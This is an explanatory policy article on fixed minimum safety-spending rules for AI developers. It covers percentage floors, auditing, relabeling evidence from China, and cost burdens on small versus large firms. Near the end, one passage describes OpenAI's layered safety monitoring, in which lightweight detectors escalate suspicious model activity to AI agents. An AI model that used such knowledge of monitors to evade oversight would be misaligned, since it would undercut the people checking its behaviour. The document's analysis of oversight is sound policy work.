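# Absolute minimum safety spending for AI developers

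## What is an absolute minimum for AI safety spending?

An absolute minimum for AI safety spending is a rule that requires each covered AI developer to devote at least a fixed amount of money, computing power or staff to safety, regardless of the developer's size. A separate test determines which developers the rule covers. Safety here means research and engineering that makes AI models less likely to cause serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, working out how it arrives at its answers, or making it harder to misuse.

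A developer of advanced AI models divides its chips among training stronger models, serving customers and safety research, so chips used for safety are unavailable for the other two. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models this division, starting from a hypothetical company that uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on stronger models, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Rivalry between companies adds to the pressure on safety work. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned that without stronger oversight, companies may push capabilities forward while cutting corners on safety. A rule that sets a minimum for safety spending is one possible response.

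Suppose a law's only requirement is that every covered developer spend at least $20 million a year on safety. The figure is illustrative and does not come from an actual bill. The minimum is the same for every developer, and it stays at $20 million however much prices rise or the industry grows.

### One small developer and one large one

Under the $20 million rule, a developer that spends $100 million a year on research and development would have to spend at least $20 million on safety, and so would one that spends $10 billion. The relative burden, meaning the required amount divided by the developer's annual research and development budget, would be 20 percent for the smaller developer and 0.2 percent for the larger one.

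A percentage floor requires a developer to devote at least a stated share of its budget or computing power to safety. A floor of 20 percent requires $20 million from a developer with a $100 million budget and $2 billion from one with a $10 billion budget, whereas an absolute minimum of $20 million requires the same amount from both. If *M* is the fixed amount, *p* the required share and *B* the budget, the absolute minimum requires *M* and the percentage floor requires *pB*. The two are equal when *B* = *M*/*p*, which is $100 million in this example. The absolute minimum requires more than the percentage floor only when the budget is smaller than that. Lowering the floor to 5 percent raises the budget at which the two are equal to $400 million.

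An outcome requirement specifies a safety result and lets the developer decide how much to spend achieving it. For example, a law might forbid developers from releasing a model until they have shown that it gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. If the small developer's model contains little knowledge of biology, a few weeks of testing might be enough to show this, for far less than $20 million. The large developer might need to spend hundreds of millions, or might fail however much it spent and have to keep the model in-house. The amounts depend on how dangerous the model is, and only indirectly on the size of the company. A small developer that somehow built a very dangerous model would have to meet the same requirement as the large one, and $20 million might not be nearly enough.

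Bengio and colleagues describe one way to run such a requirement, borrowed from aviation and medical devices. The developer bears the burden of proof and submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and shows that the system will stay within limits set by the government. They point out that this case is easier to make for a system with limited capabilities, so a weak model would pass at little cost. The main difficulty, they concede, is that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Spending rules probably appeal in large part because a regulator can measure spending, even though nobody can yet measure safety well.

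The $20 million is a minimum for total safety spending, so money that a developer already spends counts toward it. The rule costs a developer only the difference between the minimum and what it would have spent anyway. If the large developer puts 5 percent of its budget into safety, it already spends $500 million and the rule changes nothing. The small developer, with the same 5 percent, spends $5 million and has to find another $15 million, either from new investors or by cutting something else.

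### Dollars, compute, staff or an outside fund

A minimum in dollars is the most flexible version, because the developer can divide the money among salaries, chips and outside testers as it prefers.

A legislature could instead require developers to use a fixed amount of compute for safety work. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $20 million buys 10 million chip-hours, enough to keep roughly 1,140 chips running all year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. If that pace held, the computation that costs $20 million today would cost about $14 million next year and less than $4 million in five years. A compute minimum also favors experiments that use many chips, though some useful safety work, such as writing emergency procedures or having experts probe a model by hand, uses very few.

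A rule that required a fixed number of safety staff could easily become more expensive over time as salaries rose. Assuming a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, $20 million would pay for 40 people for a year. For a developer with 150 employees, that is more than a quarter of the company. Headcount is also a poor measure of what these people can do, because a researcher without access to chips or to the newest model cannot run many of the relevant experiments.

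In the last version, each developer would pay $20 million a year into a fund under a government agency or an independent body, and the fund would pay for safety research outside the company. Developers could not pass off ordinary product work as safety, since someone else would choose the projects. But the research might never involve the developer's own models, which outsiders often cannot examine closely. Gan mentions a related idea from the economist Charles Jones, who has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI work, should fund safety research. Such a tax would grow with the hardware a developer buys, so it would work more like a percentage floor than a flat payment.

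### Who counts as covered

Without some limit, the $20 million rule would apply to a university group or a three-person start-up. Legislators therefore set a coverage threshold, above which a developer or model is subject to an obligation such as the spending minimum. They can base the threshold on revenue, spending or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and the usual compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models may fall below it.

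### Duties that merely have a fixed cost

Many AI laws and bills impose tasks on developers, and some of these tasks cost about the same for every developer. For example, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would require "large" developers to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register with the government. A safety framework sets out how the developer will test for and handle serious risks. Writing one takes lawyers and researchers about as long whether the company has ten thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is largely a fixed cost, meaning one that does not vary with how much a firm produces or sells.

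A duty to write a framework is still different from a spending minimum. A developer that writes a good framework for $300,000 has met that duty, but under the $20 million rule it would have to spend another $19.7 million.

Compliance costs and an absolute minimum for safety spending are similar enough that evidence about one bears on the other. No AI developer has operated under a legal spending minimum, so its effects can't be studied directly, but companies in many industries have paid for mandatory audits and filings for decades. A firm deciding whether to enter a market compares its expected profit with the costs it must bear whatever its sales. An extra $20 million of such costs lowers the profit by $20 million, whether the money goes to auditors or safety researchers. Politicians already reason this way about compliance work. A press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes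 a supporter who commends the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to large research investments, so that smaller firms can build technology instead of dealing with red tape. This is an opinion about who bears the burden, not a measurement of it, but an absolute minimum raises the same worry.

The inference has several weaknesses, which do not all bias it in the same direction. Evidence from audits may overstate the harm of a spending minimum, because an audit fee is mostly a new expense, while a minimum gives credit for existing safety work. Legitimate safety research can also repay part of its cost because, as Gan notes, it can advance capability, which audits rarely do.

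On the other hand, compliance gets cheaper with practice, as firms reuse templates and auditors learn the job. But under a $20 million spending minimum, a developer that discovers how to do $20 million worth of safety work for $8 million must still spend the other $12 million on something. Audit costs are not perfectly fixed either, since auditors have more to examine at a company with ten models than at a company with one. Evidence from costly duties also deserves more weight here than evidence from cheap ones, because we can learn little about how firms would respond to spending $20 million a year from a study of how they respond to a $100,000 filing duty.

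### Proposals so far

The best-known numbers in this debate are shares of a budget. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and 24 other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. That would be about $3.3 billion a year for the large developer above and $33 million for the small one, though the appeal to "major tech companies" hardly applies to a firm of that size. The researchers cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that more computing power alone will not solve the open safety problems in the way that it has improved capabilities. They give no calculation for the one-third figure, describing it only as comparable to the funding for capabilities, and they don't say who would enforce it. Their list of research areas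 is also broad, including reducing bias as well as controlling autonomous systems.

Gan lists two further proposals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the 20 percent was based on the compute OpenAI held in 2023, the promised quantity did not grow when the company bought more chips. That makes the pledge closer to an absolute minimum than to a percentage floor, though it was voluntary and covered only one company. A percentage floor grows with its base. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so the amount of compute in a constant 5 percent safety share doubles too.

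The closest thing to a legal mandate is California's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act, which State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, announced in October 2026. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, it would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW does not specify the percentage, which developers count as major, or whether "research" is measured in money, staff or compute. The choice of measure could greatly change what the bill requires.

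The report is inconsistent about whether Becker had already introduced the bill or only planned to, but by December this no longer made much difference. The legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, and all pending legislation fails at that point, as legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becker would have to start again in the session that opens on December 7. Micheli expected the new legislature to take up leftover AI questions in January.

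No known law sets an absolute minimum for AI safety spending. The evidence is mostly American and consists largely of summaries, which can omit clauses but would be unlikely to omit a spending requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the California measure also lists protection for whistleblowers.

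Pending federal proposals also impose safety duties without specifying how much developers must spend on safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a duty to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another bill that would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists its duties as testing, safety plans, public reports and reviews by outside evaluators. The dollar figures in these federal texts are thresholds that determine which developers must comply.

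Outcome requirements are also scarce. ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* in the summer of 2026 that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since moved somewhat in that direction. His November 18 recommendations, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The reported recommendations do not include a required amount of spending.

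## Is a fixed amount easier to verify than a share?

A fixed amount is easier to verify in one way, because an auditor needs to know only the developer's safety spending. To check a percentage floor, the auditor also needs to know the developer's total budget, which the developer can understate.

Suppose a developer has a research and development budget of $1 billion and spends $80 million on safety. A 10 percent floor requires $100 million, so the developer is $20 million short. Its accountants then reclassify $200 million of chips and salaries from research to customer service. The budget is now $800 million, 10 percent of that is $80 million, and the developer meets the floor without doing any more safety work. Reclassifying those costs would not help under an absolute minimum of $100 million, because the developer would still be spending only $80 million on safety.

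The trick is also rather inefficient. If *p* is the required share, taking *x* dollars out of the budget lowers the requirement by only *px*, or 10 cents per dollar at a 10 percent floor. The developer therefore had to reclassify $200 million to close a $20 million gap, which it could also have closed by relabeling $20 million of ordinary research as safety. Relabeling works just as well against a fixed amount, so a fixed amount removes only the less efficient of the two methods.

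Still, a large AI developer might find the $200 million without much trouble, since research and customer services use the same chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Shifting a tenth of that from research to serving customers would lower a safety spending minimum of 10 percent of the research budget by almost $90 million.

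A developer can also make its costs look small without making false entries. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3.

How easily a share can be verified depends on which total the law uses. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure. A 10 percent floor would require about $1.27 billion if based on all operating expenses and $733 million if based on compute and infrastructure alone. Total operating expenses are harder to manipulate, because moving money between categories leaves the total unchanged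 and outside accountants already audit that total at a listed company. A share of total operating expenses would therefore be nearly as easy to verify as a fixed amount, but the safety requirement would grow with the company's spending on things like advertising.

A fixed amount has a clearer advantage if the law counts compute instead of dollars. The developer only has to show the auditor enough safety runs to meet the amount, whatever else it ran. To verify a share, the auditor has to be confident of having seen every run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four increasingly demanding levels of audit for AI developers. At level 2, which takes several months, auditors first get records of how a company allocates its compute, but they still cannot detect undisclosed training runs. A level 3 audit could detect the major ones, using detailed logs with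 cryptographic proof of their origin. Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult at present, but suggest it might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment begins soon.

So an auditor at level 2 could check a fixed quantity of safety compute, but to check a share they would also need the denominator, which they would have to take partly on trust. A developer could still falsify the fixed quantity, and Brundage and colleagues say the two lower levels are less likely to catch deliberate fraud than honest mistakes. According to KALW, Becker's California proposal combines a percentage of research with independent verification, so verifiers would need both the safety figure and the denominator.

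### Relabeling in China

A Chinese tax program called InnoCom gives some idea of which figure firms misreport in practice. It cut the corporate income tax rate for firms whose research and development (R&D) spending reached a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the program after a 2008 reform, when qualifying firms paid 15 percent instead of the standard 25. The required share was 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A firm that reached the required share got the whole tax cut at once, a jump that economists call a notch.

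The researchers used tax records from 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Firms crowded just above the threshold for their own size group, but not at the thresholds for the other groups. Some of the extra R&D they reported was real, and some was other spending relabeled as R&D. Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as a subcategory of administrative expenses, which also include items such as office equipment and business travel, so Chen and colleagues examined the other administrative expenses near the threshold. These expenses dropped sharply there. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D that such a firm needed to qualify.

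That drop alone does not measure how much firms relabeled, because firms chose whether to take part. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides how much to invest and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the research. They estimate that relabeling made up 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average, even though firms had to pass a special audit to qualify. The fraction ranged from 4.3 percent at the 10th percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the 90th. Part of the drop could reflect more careful bookkeeping or a real shift of resources, but assuming that a quarter of it did barely changed the other estimates.

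Chen and colleagues also looked for manipulation of sales and found none. The tax authority had invoices from each firm's trading partners, which made sales hard to fake, and managers may not have wanted to report low sales because sales counted toward their own performance.

InnoCom used a ratio of R&D spending to sales, so the study does not directly show how firms would respond to a fixed amount. But the firms cheated by overstating their R&D spending, which they could also do under a fixed amount, and did not manipulate their sales. This evidence suggests that replacing a share with a fixed amount would prevent very little cheating. AI developers, however, would probably understate their research budgets more often than Chinese manufacturers understated their sales, because nobody outside a developer holds invoices showing how it divided its chips between research and customers. A fixed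 amount would therefore probably prevent more cheating by AI developers than the study suggests.

If AI developers relabeled at the average Chinese rate, about $4.8 million of a $20 million minimum would go to something other than safety. The true figure could be higher, since safety research is harder to distinguish from other AI research than research is from office travel. In China, overstating R&D slightly cost a firm little, but the expected cost rose quickly with the fraction it relabeled. A developer that is $2 million short of the minimum may therefore be more tempted to relabel than one that is $15 million short. Firms with few good research opportunities relabeled the most, and a small developer that has to put a fifth of its budget into safety might be in that position once it has funded its best projects.

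Real research rose too, by 16.4 percent for the median firm that responded to the program. Chen and colleagues argue that relabeling becomes riskier for firms when the authorities concentrate their monitoring on a few of them, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than Chinese manufacturers.

### Agreeing on what is safety work

Some of the disagreement would be about definitions, and better records wouldn't settle it. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on training that teaches a model both to refuse criminal requests and to follow ordinary instructions more reliably. Auditors could agree on which runs took place and what they cost, but still disagree about whether the developer met the $20 million rule. A strict auditor who credits only pure safety work would count none of the spending and fail the developer unless it had other safety projects. A lenient auditor would count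 all of it and pass the developer. An auditor who counted half would credit $15 million, which is still too little.

The seven principles of Casper and colleagues include a strict test of this kind. They wrote the principles for coverage thresholds, where developers want their totals to look small. A developer could leave work out of its total if the work is done only to reduce risks to society and does not also make the model more capable. Examples include filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data and testing a model for national security risks. A developer gains by calling its work safety in that setting, as it would under a spending minimum, so the safeguard that Casper and colleagues propose is relevant here. The developer would have to give a rigorous, auditable justification of why the activity reduces risk without adding capability.

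The strict test would exclude a lot of useful research from a spending minimum. Gan's point that safety research can advance capability applies to much of what developers do, including work on how a model reaches its answers. But developers have commercial reasons to fund research that improves their products, so counting it toward the minimum may lead to little extra research. A legislature could avoid case-by-case arguments by publishing a list of eligible activities, but the list would go out of date. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

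### The price of a chip-hour

A developer that rents chips can show the auditor an invoice, but one that owns its chips has to choose a price for using them. It could count only electricity and wear, or charge itself what a cloud company would charge a customer. It could also claim the revenue it lost by not selling the chip time, which might be the highest figure if customers want more chip time than the company has.

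Say a developer has $10 million of safety payroll and uses 4 million chip-hours for safety. If it values each chip-hour at $2, its safety spending comes to $18 million, below the required $20 million. Valuing them at $2.50 instead brings the total to $20 million, so the developer can comply without doing any more safety work.

A percentage floor is less vulnerable to this, provided the auditor requires one price for all the developer's chips. Suppose the same developer's total budget is 60 million chip-hours plus $60 million of other costs. At $2 a chip-hour, the budget is $180 million and safety's share is 10 percent. At $2.50, the budget grows to $210 million but safety spending grows only to $20 million, so the share falls to 9.5 percent. The higher price would raise the share if safety work used more compute per dollar than the rest of the company, but the effect would still be smaller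 than under a fixed amount, because the total budget would rise along with safety spending. If the law measured everything in chip-hours, the price would have no effect.

A regulator could remove most of the discretion by publishing a price for compute each quarter. Casper and colleagues accept estimates based on the market value of compute, which they compare to the "fair value" estimates common in financial accounting. They are discussing a developer that buys access to another company's model and doesn't know how much compute its queries used, but market prices could also be used to value compute on chips a developer owns. The regulator would need to publish separate prices for different generations of chips, since an hour on an old chip provides much less computation.

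### Staff time and project records

Payroll records show who worked for a company and what they earned, but not how they divided their time. If 100 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and the company claims they spend 40 percent of their time on safety, it can report $20 million in safety spending. If the true figure is 20 percent, it spent only $10 million. The company could require timesheets, but engineers would fill them in knowing which answer their employer wanted. Casper and colleagues' accounting principles don't address this problem because they exclude human labor.

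A simpler rule would credit only people who work full-time on a safety team. An auditor could check that against an organization chart and some interviews. The rule would ignore safety work by engineers in product teams, and a company might reassign people to the safety team without changing their work.

The principles are more useful to an auditor for checking compute. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemized report that justifies every exemption and explains every estimate. For a spending minimum, the report might list each project's chips, hours and price, and the reason it counts as safety. The researchers would also count everything a developer uses on a project, including training branches it later discards. That seems right for safety research too, since a failed experiment can still be genuine research. They would not count resources the developer got free from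 others, so a developer that downloaded a public set of safety tests would get no credit for what it cost someone else to write them.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Replacing data written by people with machine-generated data, for example, saves money but uses much more compute. A spending minimum could similarly require developers to report both dollars and chip-hours for each project. An auditor could then divide dollars by chip-hours and ask about any project with an unusual result. Casper and colleagues present their recommendations as principles rather than finished standards, and they expect gray areas to remain.

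### Which spending is easiest to prove

A payment to an outside fund is the easiest to prove. The developer has a bank record, the fund has a receipt, and the auditor does not have to price chips, examine timesheets or judge what counts as safety. The auditor would mainly have to check that the developer doesn't control the fund and that the money doesn't come back to the developer, for example through a contract to rent its chips.

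Payments to an outside evaluator also leave records on both sides, but the auditor must check that the evaluator is independent and the price is reasonable. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes one approach, in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A California bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), proposed an enrollment process for AI auditors and minimum standards for their work.

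Evaluations alone would cost less than $20 million a year at anything near current prices. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

Audited payroll comes next. Tax filings and bank transfers show that the staff exist and what they earn, so inventing 40 researchers would be risky. The weak point is what the staff work on, which the auditor has to learn from interviews and project documents.

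Internal compute logs are the hardest to verify because the developer produces them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors working at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust. A cryptographic record might prove that a job ran on 1,000 chips for a week and that nobody later altered the log, but the developer would still choose the label "safety" for the job, and someone would have to check that label against the code and the results.

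Under this ranking, work inside the company on its newest models is the hardest to document, but an outside fund may never get access to those models. A law that credited only outside payments would be easy to enforce but could leave the most relevant research unfunded. As a compromise, a legislature could require part of the minimum as an outside payment and accept weaker proof for the rest. Stronger proof might not be worth its price for a small developer. A level 3 audit at, say, $3 million a year would add 15 percent to a $20 million minimum, although it would examine much more than spending.

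### Real spending with little result

Under either a fixed amount or a percentage floor, perfect records would show that a developer spent the required money, but not whether the spending made its models safer. A developer could repeatedly run a test that its model has already passed, using 1,000 chips for ten weeks. That would use 1.68 million chip-hours and add about $3.4 million to its safety spending at $2 an hour. The logs would be accurate, the price would be fair, and the work would clearly be for safety.

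An auditor could ask outside scientists to review the projects, as funders of academic research do. This would exclude the worst projects, but the spending rule would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. The reviewers would also have to tell a useless project from a good one that happened to fail, often without seeing confidential details of the model.

The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers look at results instead of spending. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, describes a system of licensed verifiers who judge whether a developer has adequately mitigated catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved inadequate in practice. Verifiers could ignore the developer's payroll and chip prices, but they would have to judge whether the safeguards work, and a mistake about that could go unnoticed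 for much longer than a missing bank transfer.

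## How much heavier is the same amount for a small developer?

The relative burden is *r* = *F*/*B*, where *F* is the required amount and *B* is the developer's annual research and development budget. Because *F* is the same for everyone, a developer with a tenth of another's budget bears ten times the relative burden. The table shows this for a minimum of $20 million. Its last column assumes that each developer already spends 5 percent of its budget on safety and has to add only enough to reach the minimum.

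| Annual R&D budget | Relative burden | Extra spending needed, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | 45% |
| $400 million | 5% | 0 |
| $4 billion | 0.5% | 0 |
| $40 billion | 0.05% | 0 |

The minimum takes up a smaller share of a larger budget, and it requires no extra spending from developers with budgets of $400 million or more. In general, a developer that already spends a share *s* of its budget *B* on safety must add *F*/*B* − *s* of that budget, or nothing once the budget reaches *F*/*s*. If developers spent only 2 percent on safety, the minimum would require extra spending from every developer with a budget below $1 billion.

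The extra cost depends on a developer's current safety spending as well as its size. If a developer with a $200 million budget already spends 10 percent of it on safety, it doesn't have to add anything. If it spends only 2 percent, it must add $16 million, which is 8 percent of its budget.

### Where real developers fall on the scale

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to estimate because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That excludes researchers' pay, so its total research budget must be larger.

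Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months, which implies costs of about $17 billion. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of this on serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and payments to partners. The remaining $11.4 billion covers research and general administration, so it is an upper limit on research spending. At that pace, Anthropic's research budget was between $12 billion and $23 billion a year, and a $20 million minimum would have been 0.09 to 0.17 percent of it.

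*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. With the operating loss, that means Anthropic spent about $17.6 billion in those three months, more than in the previous six. Short-term compute alone cost $5 billion. A half-percent increase in the price of that compute would have added $25 million, more than a full year's minimum safety spending.

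Anthropic's accounts from when it was much smaller show roughly how the rule would affect a mid-sized developer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue and operating losses that imply total costs of $592 million in 2023 and $3.37 billion in 2024. The 2025 total was much higher, partly because it included $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

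The figures for other developers are older and rougher. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Mistral, a French developer, raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025. If it spent all of that on research over four years, its research budget would be around $500 million a year, but this is little more than a guess. At the small end, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds fully open models. The institute also has other funding.

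| Developer | Annual amount | Share that $20 million would take |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's open-model project | $30 million | 66% |
| Mistral, assumed budget | $500 million | 4% |
| Anthropic in 2023, total costs | $592 million | 3.4% |
| Anthropic in 2024, total costs | $3.37 billion | 0.6% |
| OpenAI in 2024, research compute | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic in early 2026, research compute at an annual rate | at least $11.9 billion | at most 0.17% |

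The rows are not strictly comparable because some use total costs and others use research compute. Total costs are larger than the research budget, so they make the burden look too small. Research compute leaves out salaries, so it makes the burden look too large. Correcting for this might double or halve a percentage, which is a small change compared with the almost 400-fold difference between the top and bottom rows.

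The budget also doesn't show how easily a company can raise money. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At an interest rate of 4 percent, that would earn $20 million in a day and a half. A start-up worth $200 million would have to give investors about 9 percent of the company to raise $20 million, and it would need another $20 million a year later.

### What developers disclose about safety

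Anthropic could satisfy the $20 million rule by spending less than 0.2% of its research budget on safety, and it almost certainly spends far more than that. Its accounts don't show this, because they divide costs into serving customers, research, and sales and marketing, and safety work could fall under any of these. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also shares its compute across training, research and customers, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

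Anthropic does have a general legal commitment to safety, though it doesn't specify an amount of spending. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has some reason to do that in a document addressed to investors, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up.

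Turning away dangerous customers is one of the more useful things a developer can do, but the lost revenue would not count toward a spending minimum. Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that customers who violated Anthropic's policies brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September, and that the company cut them off in August. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic took in over those nine months. The policies they broke may have had little to do with safety, since companies also ban customers for commercial reasons.

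OpenAI has disclosed even less about its total. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said long-term research takes the majority of its compute and investment. That includes work on making models stronger, so the share for safety can't be inferred from his statement. Researchers at OpenAI apply to executives for compute, according to the article, and those outside the main language-model work often received too little or none, so a safety team can be short of chips even at a very rich company.

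OpenAI's most specific figure is for its new safety monitoring, which the company said in August 2026 adds about 20 percent to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka explains in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* that the 20 percent applies only to the compute used to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's whole budget, and that the overhead varies a lot with the workload. Xataka's headline nevertheless claims that AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to the problem.

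The monitoring starts with detectors that take little compute and examine the model's internal activity for each token, a small piece of text, as the model produces it. Suspicious cases go to increasingly capable AI agents, which analyze them and decide what to do. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the model for good results, and during tests in which the model can use tools. OpenAI requires it for all use of Astra, a stronger model with notable hacking abilities.

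### Fixed and variable parts of the bill

The cost of a safety duty is usually part fixed and part variable, or *C* = *a* + *vx*, where *a* is the fixed cost, *x* is the amount of activity and *v* is the cost per unit of activity. For OpenAI's monitoring, *v* is about 0.2, or 20 cents per dollar of monitored compute. A small developer with $5 million of monitored compute would therefore pay $1 million for monitoring, and a large one with $5 billion would pay $1 billion. Apart from the fixed cost of building the monitor, monitoring would cost both the same share of their spending on monitored compute. A developer would need $100 million of monitored compute before monitoring alone cost $20 million.

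Other industries have variable costs of this kind too. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that quality rules raise the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete by 23 percent and its steel by 41 percent. A plant that uses half as much steel has half the extra cost. By contrast, the environmental impact statements that US law requires for major federal projects cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, and a small project may need a statement almost as long as a big project's.

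Audits of AI developers are closer to a fixed cost. A basic audit at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost 0.75 to 1.5 percent of a $40 million budget, and a much deeper one at $3 million a year would cost 7.5 percent. Brundage leads an institute that promotes such audits, so the estimates could be low.

California estimated that complying with a related law, its 2018 consumer privacy act, would initially cost all businesses together about $55 billion. The state's impact assessment assumed $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee, 2.5 times the $2,000 per employee that a firm with 1,000 would pay. These were assumptions made before the rules took effect, not measurements of what firms later paid.

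A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product) would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the EU's AI Act, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, used figures from the study to warn that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. The study's researchers objected that many companies already have such a system and would not have to pay for it again. A spending minimum similarly gives credit for existing safety work. The EU requirements apply to products such as hiring software, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

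All of these amounts are far below $20 million. A developer with a $40 million budget could pay for a basic audit, write a safety framework and monitor its models for perhaps $2 million, or 5 percent of the total. A legislature could lower the minimum to that level. But Anthropic incurred $2 million in costs about every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a minimum that a small developer can afford would have no effect on the large ones.

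### What banks and listed companies pay

No one has measured compliance costs across AI developers of different sizes, but economists have done so for banks. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) used a survey of community banks in the United States. Banks with less than $100 million in assets attributed an average of 8.7 percent of their non-interest expenses (roughly the costs of running the bank) to regulatory compliance. For banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, the average was 2.9 percent.

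The smallest banks in the survey therefore bore three times the relative burden of the largest. A truly fixed cost would produce a bigger difference. Every bank in the largest group had more than ten times the assets of any bank in the smallest, so if running costs grow in line with assets, a fixed cost would be more than ten times as heavy for the small banks. Since the actual ratio was three, the large banks must have paid at least three times as much for compliance as the small ones. The survey supports the claim that regulation is heavier for small firms, and it also suggests that an absolute minimum would put considerably more of the relative burden on them than ordinary regulation does.

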